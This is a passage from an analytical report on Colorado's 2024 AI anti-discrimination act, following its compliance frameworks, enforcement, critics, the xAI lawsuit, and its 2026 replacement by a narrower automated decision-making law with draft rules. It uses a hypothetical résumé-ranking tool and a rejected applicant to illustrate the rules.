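Second, the company had to show that it was "otherwise in compliance" with a recognized risk management framework. Rodriguez left this out on the Regulatory Oversight podcast, where he said companies got both the presumption and the defense as long as they had found and fixed the error and notified the attorney general. The defense did not require notifying anyone, though a deployer could lose the presumption by failing to report discrimination it had discovered, because that failure violated section 1703.

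### Complying with voluntary guidance

The first framework the act named was the NIST AI RMF, which the institute published in January 2023. It sorts the work into four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies, training and who is responsible for what.
- **Map** means setting out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure** means testing for those problems and tracking them, including evaluating bias.
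- **Manage** means deciding which risks to tackle first, acting on them and planning how to shut a system down if necessary.

For the ranking tool, the company might have put its head of hiring in charge, listed older applicants as a group at risk, compared selection rates by age every quarter and stopped using the tool for any job where a gap appeared.

A company would have struggled to prove that it complied with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST wrote the framework as voluntary guidance, says it is not a checklist, and lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate. Two companies could follow it faithfully and accept very different gaps in outcomes between groups. NIST also does not certify organizations, so a court would have had to decide what counted as compliance, unless the attorney general had first done so by rule.

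The act also named ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 for how an organization manages its AI systems. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets the standard's requirements. A certificate is much easier to show a court, though it is better evidence of a company's procedures than of whether a particular tool treats people fairly.

The act treated the NIST framework and the ISO standard inconsistently. The clause on the deployer's risk program listed them as alternatives, and the program only had to be "reasonable considering" the guidance. The defense, however, required compliance with the NIST framework "and" the ISO standard. Lawmakers may have wanted a stricter test for a defense that could defeat a whole case, but a drafting slip seems at least as likely. The summaries by NAAG and Shook, Hardy & Bacon describe the defense without mentioning the ISO standard.

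Each clause also allowed another recognized framework if it was substantially equivalent to the act's requirements or stricter, as well as any framework the attorney general designated. This might have helped a company that followed only one of the two documents. But because the clause required "another" framework, a company relying on the NIST framework alone would have had to argue that the word covered a document the act had just named.

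### Who could sue, and for how much

Section 1706 gave the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce the act, although Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) says that district attorneys would share the work. A violation counted as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which carries a civil penalty of up to $20,000. Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act*, the summary of a 2019 law, shows that the law raised this maximum from $2,000 and the maximum for violations against elderly people from $10,000 to $50,000.

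Each consumer or transaction involved counts as a separate violation under the statute's text on FindLaw. If all 200 applicants had lived in Colorado and the 400-employee company had told none of them about the ranking tool, the maximum penalty would have been $4 million. Failing to give reasons to the 199 people it rejected could have added almost as much, though a court could have imposed far less in both cases.

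The introduced bill let the attorney general demand a developer's documents only if they were relevant to an investigation. The enacted act dropped that condition, so he could have made spot checks. Companies did not waive attorney-client privilege by handing documents over, and the public could not obtain them under the state's open-records law.

David Stauss, the privacy lawyer on the podcast, said that companies dealing with such rules often write two assessments, one for outsiders and one that their lawyers keep privileged. This is a weakness because the attorney general might have received only the tidy version and been unable to obtain the frank one.

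The attorney general could have filled some of the act's gaps by making rules, including on what a company had to show to earn the presumption or the defense. His office began preparing for rulemaking with *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for Colorado's Anti-Discrimination in AI Act* (2024). By the summer of 2026, the office was taking comments on rules for the act that replaced the Colorado AI Act.

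Dana, the rejected applicant, could not have sued over a missing notice, because the act barred private lawsuits for violations, but she could have complained to the attorney general. She could also have sued under existing civil-rights law, because section 1706(5) preserved other legal claims. The company could not have used the act's presumption or defense in that suit. The act's notices would probably have made such a suit easier to start, and the act would not have stopped her lawyers from seeking the company's unprivileged assessments in court.

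### Polis's objections

Governor Polis wrote to legislators about his reservations on the day he signed the bill. He said that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct and that this one differed by "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He asked the legislature to reexamine this approach before the act took effect.

Polis's objection is weaker than it looks. US employment and lending law already covered disparate impact, and advocates at the Center for Democracy & Technology called a discriminatory-impact standard a "central tenet of our civil rights laws", according to NAAG. The definition had also included the word "unlawful" since the bill was introduced, which arguably meant that the act prohibited no disparity that other laws allowed. And the general duty required reasonable care, so a bad result alone did not breach it. But Polis had a point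 about uncertainty, because a company could not always have known whether a disparity was unlawful.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, praised the letter in *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* and said it read almost like a veto notice. The article endorses Polis's complaint about regulating results but then argues that AI policy should focus on "actual algorithmic outputs and outcomes", which is hard to reconcile with that complaint. Its better argument is against making companies search for discrimination before anyone has found any.

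In his letter, Polis also warned of "a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI", according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. He was wrong to say "all", because most of the duties applied only to high-risk systems. He knew this, since the same letter said the bill "targets 'high risk' AI systems", as JD Supra's *Colorado’s First of its Kind Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* reported.

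The description "complex" was fair. Colorado's Judicial Department thought the act covered any work a computer completed without a human, and estimated it would need $673,957 and the equivalent of 7.6 full-time employees in the first year. The legislature's fiscal analysts read the definition more narrowly and budgeted nothing.

His most serious concern was about creating "a separate anti-discrimination framework for AI systems only", as Colorado Newsline quoted him. Under the act, a recruiter who read all 200 résumés herself and favored men would have owed Dana no notice, reasons or appeal. One answer is that a recruiter's prejudice affects the people she assesses, while a flaw in one vendor's tool can affect applicants at hundreds of employers. That justifies testing the tool, but it is a less convincing reason to give an appeal only to people rejected by software.

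### The complaint that the act was too soft

Others thought the act required too little. The attorney general's office had testified that the bill might contain too few guardrails, The Sum & Substance reported. At the April hearing, Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO objected that the bill relied on companies to report themselves and gave developers a presumption that they had not meant to discriminate, which she called "self-regulation under the guise of innovation" (The Sum & Substance).

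Forseth misdescribed the presumption, which concerned care, not intent. Calling the law "self-regulation" also goes too far, since the attorney general could demand documents and seek penalties for each person affected. But she was right that much depended on companies' own assessments and tests, which the attorney general would have needed time and staff to check. The fiscal note provided no new money for this. It assumed that companies would obey the law and that the attorney general's department could handle any complaints within its existing budget.

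Consumer groups supported the act but wanted it stronger. Consumer Reports called for tougher enforcement and warned that companies could hide evidence of discrimination by labeling it a trade secret. The act partly guarded against this by requiring a deployer that withheld information from a consumer to say so and give a basis for withholding it.

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The Colorado Sun that the enforcement provisions were "very weak". He added that the bill was as good as he could have hoped for, given that it originated in model legislation from an HR technology company. He meant Workday, which said it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. Workday, a major seller of hiring software, congratulated Polis on the bill's passage. It evidently found the act acceptable, though that doesn't prove the act was weak.

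During the debate in May 2024, Rodriguez answered businesses that complained by saying that if they would not be accountable for their systems, "I don't know what kinds of businesses you should have," according to Legal Dive. He presented the act as a first step to those who wanted it to go further. On the podcast in January 2026, he said that AI systems were new and would make errors, and that he hoped lawmakers would eventually "incorporate more liability".

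His remark there that the act was "really asking them to try" reasonably describes the duty of care, but not the requirement to give notices. A company that forgot to tell Dana about the ranking tool would have violated the act however hard it had tried. It could have escaped a penalty only by catching the omission itself, curing it and proving that it otherwise complied with a recognized framework.

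## How the act was revised, challenged and replaced, June 2024 to December 2026

On 13 June 2024, less than four weeks after signing the act, Polis published a letter with Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez promising to narrow it. Local businesses had warned them of high costs, job losses and trouble raising capital. The three planned to limit the definition of AI to the riskiest systems and to regulate developers rather than the smaller companies that use their software. They also wanted to replace "a proactive disclosure regime" with investigations by the attorney general after the fact. A rejected applicant such as Dana would then have appealed to the attorney general instead of the employer.

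Rodriguez was conceding a lot, since notice to consumers had been central to his case that spring. He later defended risk assessments more firmly. In January 2026, when the host of Regulatory Oversight asked about President Trump's plan for an order against "onerous" state AI laws, Rodriguez replied, "my bill requires a risk assessment. Is that onerous?" He added that the word's meaning would change with every administration. The two positions are just about compatible, because companies would have kept their assessments on file unless the attorney general asked for them. But a company has to write an assessment before anything goes wrong, and the letter's approach was to act afterward.

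### Two failed revisions and a delay

The task force that Rodriguez chaired reported in early 2025 without settling the main disputes. He then sponsored SB 25-318, which would have narrowed the right to appeal, among other changes, but the bill failed that May. Rodriguez did not join Polis, Weiser, the mayor of Denver and three of Colorado's members of Congress in asking the legislature to delay the act until January 2027, a request described in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

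Polis called a special session for August 2025, partly to deal with the act, which Weiser was by then calling "really problematic". Rodriguez sponsored a bill that would have reduced the act to disclosure requirements. It stalled over joint liability, under which someone who proves discrimination can collect the full damages from either the developer or the deployer, regardless of which was more to blame. Unable to agree on liability, legislators rewrote the bill to delay the act until 30 June 2026.

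### The lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court to stop him from enforcing the act. The company argued that the act covered Grok, its general-purpose language model, because recruiters can use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it to speed up underwriting.

xAI argued mainly on free speech grounds, saying the act would force it to change Grok's answers to suit Colorado's views on race. This argument is weak because the duty of care concerned unlawful discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and the like, not what Grok tells a user about politics.

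xAI had a better argument against the required disclosures. Courts are more lenient when a state makes businesses disclose facts that are not controversial. xAI replied that a statement about the risk of discrimination is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, since researchers disagree about how to measure bias. They do disagree, and the pymetrics audit shows how much the choice of measure can matter. xAI also said that Colorado could test models itself and that AI companies already publish such tests. That may be true of a public chatbot, but the state can't easily test a hiring tool that a vendor licenses privately. The example xAI gave from its own testing was also beside the point, because it concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user.

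xAI's second argument was that Colorado was regulating business in other states. The act protected Colorado residents wherever they were, so xAI gave the example of a Coloradan visiting a clinic in another state that used Grok for a medical decision. It relied on a Supreme Court opinion about laws that regulate out-of-state deals "by those with no connection to the State". xAI fits that description poorly, since it says it has customers and many registered users in Colorado. It also argued that, even if the court rejected this argument, the act's burden on interstate commerce far outweighed any local benefit.

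xAI also called the act unconstitutionally vague. It said that terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "historical discrimination" were unclear, and that the official who enforced the act would decide what they meant. Here Colorado's own officials had helped the company. It quoted the June 2024 letter and Weiser's remark against them, and Rodriguez had said in January that key terms needed fine-tuning. A law can need better drafting without being unconstitutional, though.

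Finally, xAI argued that the act violated equal protection, the constitutional guarantee against unjustified discrimination by the state, because of its exception for diversity. In the opening pages of its filing, xAI described the exception as a license for discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". That description omits that the exception applied only to expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants, a limit xAI quoted much later. An employer could have used AI to advertise a job more widely, but the exception did not obviously let it prefer one race when hiring.

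The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Federal law lets the department intervene in an equal-protection case of general public importance, and Weiser did not oppose the move. The intervention was the Trump administration's first step in court to limit state regulation of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

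The department also attacked the diversity exception, and an official said such laws infect products with "woke DEI ideology" (Justice Department, 2026). Its broader argument, about disparate impact, was that a company would have to monitor its results by race and sex and correct the risk of unlawful disparities before any court had found a violation. The safest correction, it argued, would be to adjust the system until results were equal across groups, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance" (complaint quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *xAI v. Weiser*).

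The argument has some merit, since adding race and sex to the model corrected its errors in the lending audit by Coots and colleagues. But a company can often reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by race or sex, for instance by no longer penalizing gaps in employment. The argument also seems too broad, because it would cast doubt on the federal employment and lending rules that already cover disparate impact.

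Rodriguez thought the suit had no merit. No court has yet said whether he was right.

### Who suspended enforcement

Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement, as press accounts said, and a court order now binds him to it. xAI and Weiser filed a joint motion on 24 April, and a revised version added the Justice Department. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the revised motion three days later in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026). He reasoned that a pause would save the parties the cost of litigating and not harm xAI. He did not rule on the constitutional claims.

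The order bars Weiser from enforcing the act or opening an investigation over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI intends to request this temporary ban and must do so within 28 days after the final adoption of rules implementing the law.

The order also covers any law that replaced SB 24-205 in the same legislative session, so it covers the 2026 act. Its wording does not limit the protection to xAI. Read literally, it prevents the attorney general from punishing any company for a violation in the first weeks of 2027, and perhaps for much longer. As of 16 November 2026, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket showed no request for an injunction. The latest activity was a lawyer's withdrawal on 2 October.

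xAI will probably have to rewrite its complaint, as the order allows. The 2026 act has no duty of care and no diversity exception, so the equal-protection claims have lost their main targets. The objections to compelled disclosure and to Colorado's reach over other states could survive, in weaker form.

### What the 2026 act kept and dropped

The replacement came from a working group that Polis had convened at the suggestion of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The group met partly in private and released a draft in March 2026. Rodriguez and other Democratic leaders introduced a nearly identical bill on 1 May, twelve days before the session ended. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May.

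The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which processes personal data to produce outputs, such as scores or rankings, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. Its duties apply when an output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The bill covers much the same areas as the original act, but leaves out legal services.

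The act dropped the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the risk management programs, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes. It also dropped the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. Vendors must still give customers documentation of a tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and must tell them about important updates.

The new text also fixed some of the old act's drafting. The definition of ADMT now excludes calculators and spell-checkers outright. It also excludes a general-purpose chatbot, but only if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and a use policy forbids using its output in them. The policy therefore has a legal effect it lacked in 2024. Insurers keep their exemption for the business of insurance, but it no longer covers their hiring.

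The 400-employee company's résumé-ranking tool is still covered, because the act lists ranking as a way to influence a decision. But the company no longer needs an assessment, annual review or risk program. It has to tell applicants that it uses the tool, and a prominent notice or link on the application page is enough.

The company has 30 days after rejecting Dana to send her a plain description of the decision and the tool's role in it. It must also explain her rights and how she can request details about the tool, including its name, version and developer and the types and sources of data it used. The new act doesn't expressly require the company to give her the principal reasons for the rejection, as the 2024 act would have, so she may learn that a tool ranked her low without learning why.

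If the tool misread a date on her résumé, she can have the date corrected, but she cannot demand a correction of the ranking itself. She can also ask for a human review. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to overturn the decision, look at primary evidence such as her résumé, and not default to the tool's output. The 2024 act described the review in less demanding terms. But the company now owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", whereas the old test was technical feasibility. An employer with thousands of rejected applicants might well argue that reviewing them all was feasible but not commercially reasonable.

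A company with 30 employees has the same duties, because the exemption for small deployers is gone. In their June 2024 letter, the officials promised to shift the burden from deployers to developers, and from notices to investigations. The resulting law does nearly the reverse, since it mostly requires deployers to send notices.

#### Fault and the right to cure

The 2026 act also addressed the liability dispute that had defeated the disclosure bill in 2025. If someone sues under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws over a decision that ADMT influenced, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed. If Dana won $100,000 and the court assigned 70% of the fault to the developer, the developer would owe $70,000, unless existing law made it liable for more. A developer is not liable under this provision if the deployer used the tool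 in a way the developer did not intend, document, market or contract for.

The act also voids contract terms that make one party cover the other's liability for the other's own discriminatory acts. A large vendor therefore can't use its standard contract to shift its share of the liability to the employer, though it can still buy insurance.

The attorney general alone enforces the act's own requirements. Until 2030, if he thinks a company can fix a violation, he must notify the company and give it 60 days to do so before he sues. He can skip this step if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

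### Why the law shrank

On 5 May 2026, Rodriguez gave a Senate committee two reasons for the 2024 act's failure, according to Colorado Newsline's *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). One was spending by technology companies, which he joked could have paid for a new Capitol wing with a ballroom. The other was that the Trump administration had "decided to go a different direction on regulating AI". He said of the new bill, "It's not as comprehensive, and I am not happy with that."

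Both reasons are plausible, but neither explains how the retreat began. Rodriguez signed the letter promising a narrower law and citing complaints from Colorado businesses in June 2024, seven months before Trump returned to office. The article gives no figure for the spending, and it notes that California, Texas and Utah had gone ahead with their own AI rules despite Trump's opposition.

Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, who sat on the working group, told the committee that all sides had made concessions and warned that changes could upset the balance. Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber, another member, said the result showed what happens "when you put the right people in the room". She had asked for a task force before the 2024 act passed.

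Rodriguez made one important change to their draft. It had given companies up to 90 days to cure violations and set no end date for this allowance, which he called a "get-out-of-jail-free card". His bill cut the period to 60 days and ended the allowance in 2030. He said companies should know by then whether they are giving a disclosure.

He also described the compromise more favorably, saying that it kept his basic goals and that the threat of liability still encouraged companies to test their systems. This is in tension with his complaint to the committee that the bill had been reduced to "no testing, no requirements", though both can be true. A vendor that can't shift its liability by contract has more reason to test. But the incentive works only if people sue, and Dana's notice will cover only her own rejection, not whether the tool ranks older applicants low in some jobs. Only the company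 and its vendor are likely to have the data to see that, and the law no longer requires them to check.

### The attorney general's rules

The act required Weiser to write rules by 1 January 2027 on explanations after a rejection and on correction and human review. He could also write rules on what "materially influence" means. His office published a first draft on 11 August 2026. According to Byte Back, the draft covered all of these and extended duties to "midstream" developers. The office promised a revision by 23 September, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, but the revised draft is dated 6 October.

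Crenshaw (2026) set out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to the October draft in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The main objection was to a rule under which a tool's output was presumed to have influenced a decision if it was about the person affected, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision agreed with it. A company could rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw argued that the rule treats correlation as causation, because a good reviewer and a good tool will often agree.

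They will, but the employer knows how it reached its decision and the applicant doesn't, so it makes sense for the employer to produce the evidence. The legislature also expressly allowed the attorney general to write presumptions on this point.

Crenshaw also opposed a rule that would make companies name the sources of their data, such as particular data brokers or former employers, instead of giving categories. The act requires both "categories" and "sources", and Dana could hardly correct a broker's mistake without knowing which broker made it. Crenshaw's stronger objection was that the draft assumes a company knows where its vendor got the data. The act requires this information only to the extent that the vendor has supplied it.

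The draft would also let Dana see her final rank, which Crenshaw said could help people reverse-engineer a scoring system. He also wrote that, for human review, the act requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. That leaves out the requirements to consider primary evidence and not default to the tool's output, which are what stop reviewers from approving that output automatically.

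At the hearing on 26 October, business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months after the final rules. Weiser's office had said only that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw pointed out that this statement does not bind the office. For now, the April court order gives companies firmer protection.

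Consumer groups thought the draft was too weak. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". EPIC filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay.

No final rules appear to have come out by 5 December 2026. The act's text sets the start date of 1 January without requiring the rules to be complete, although Davis Polk describes the start as depending on them. In the court case, xAI must ask for its injunction within 28 days of the rules' final adoption.
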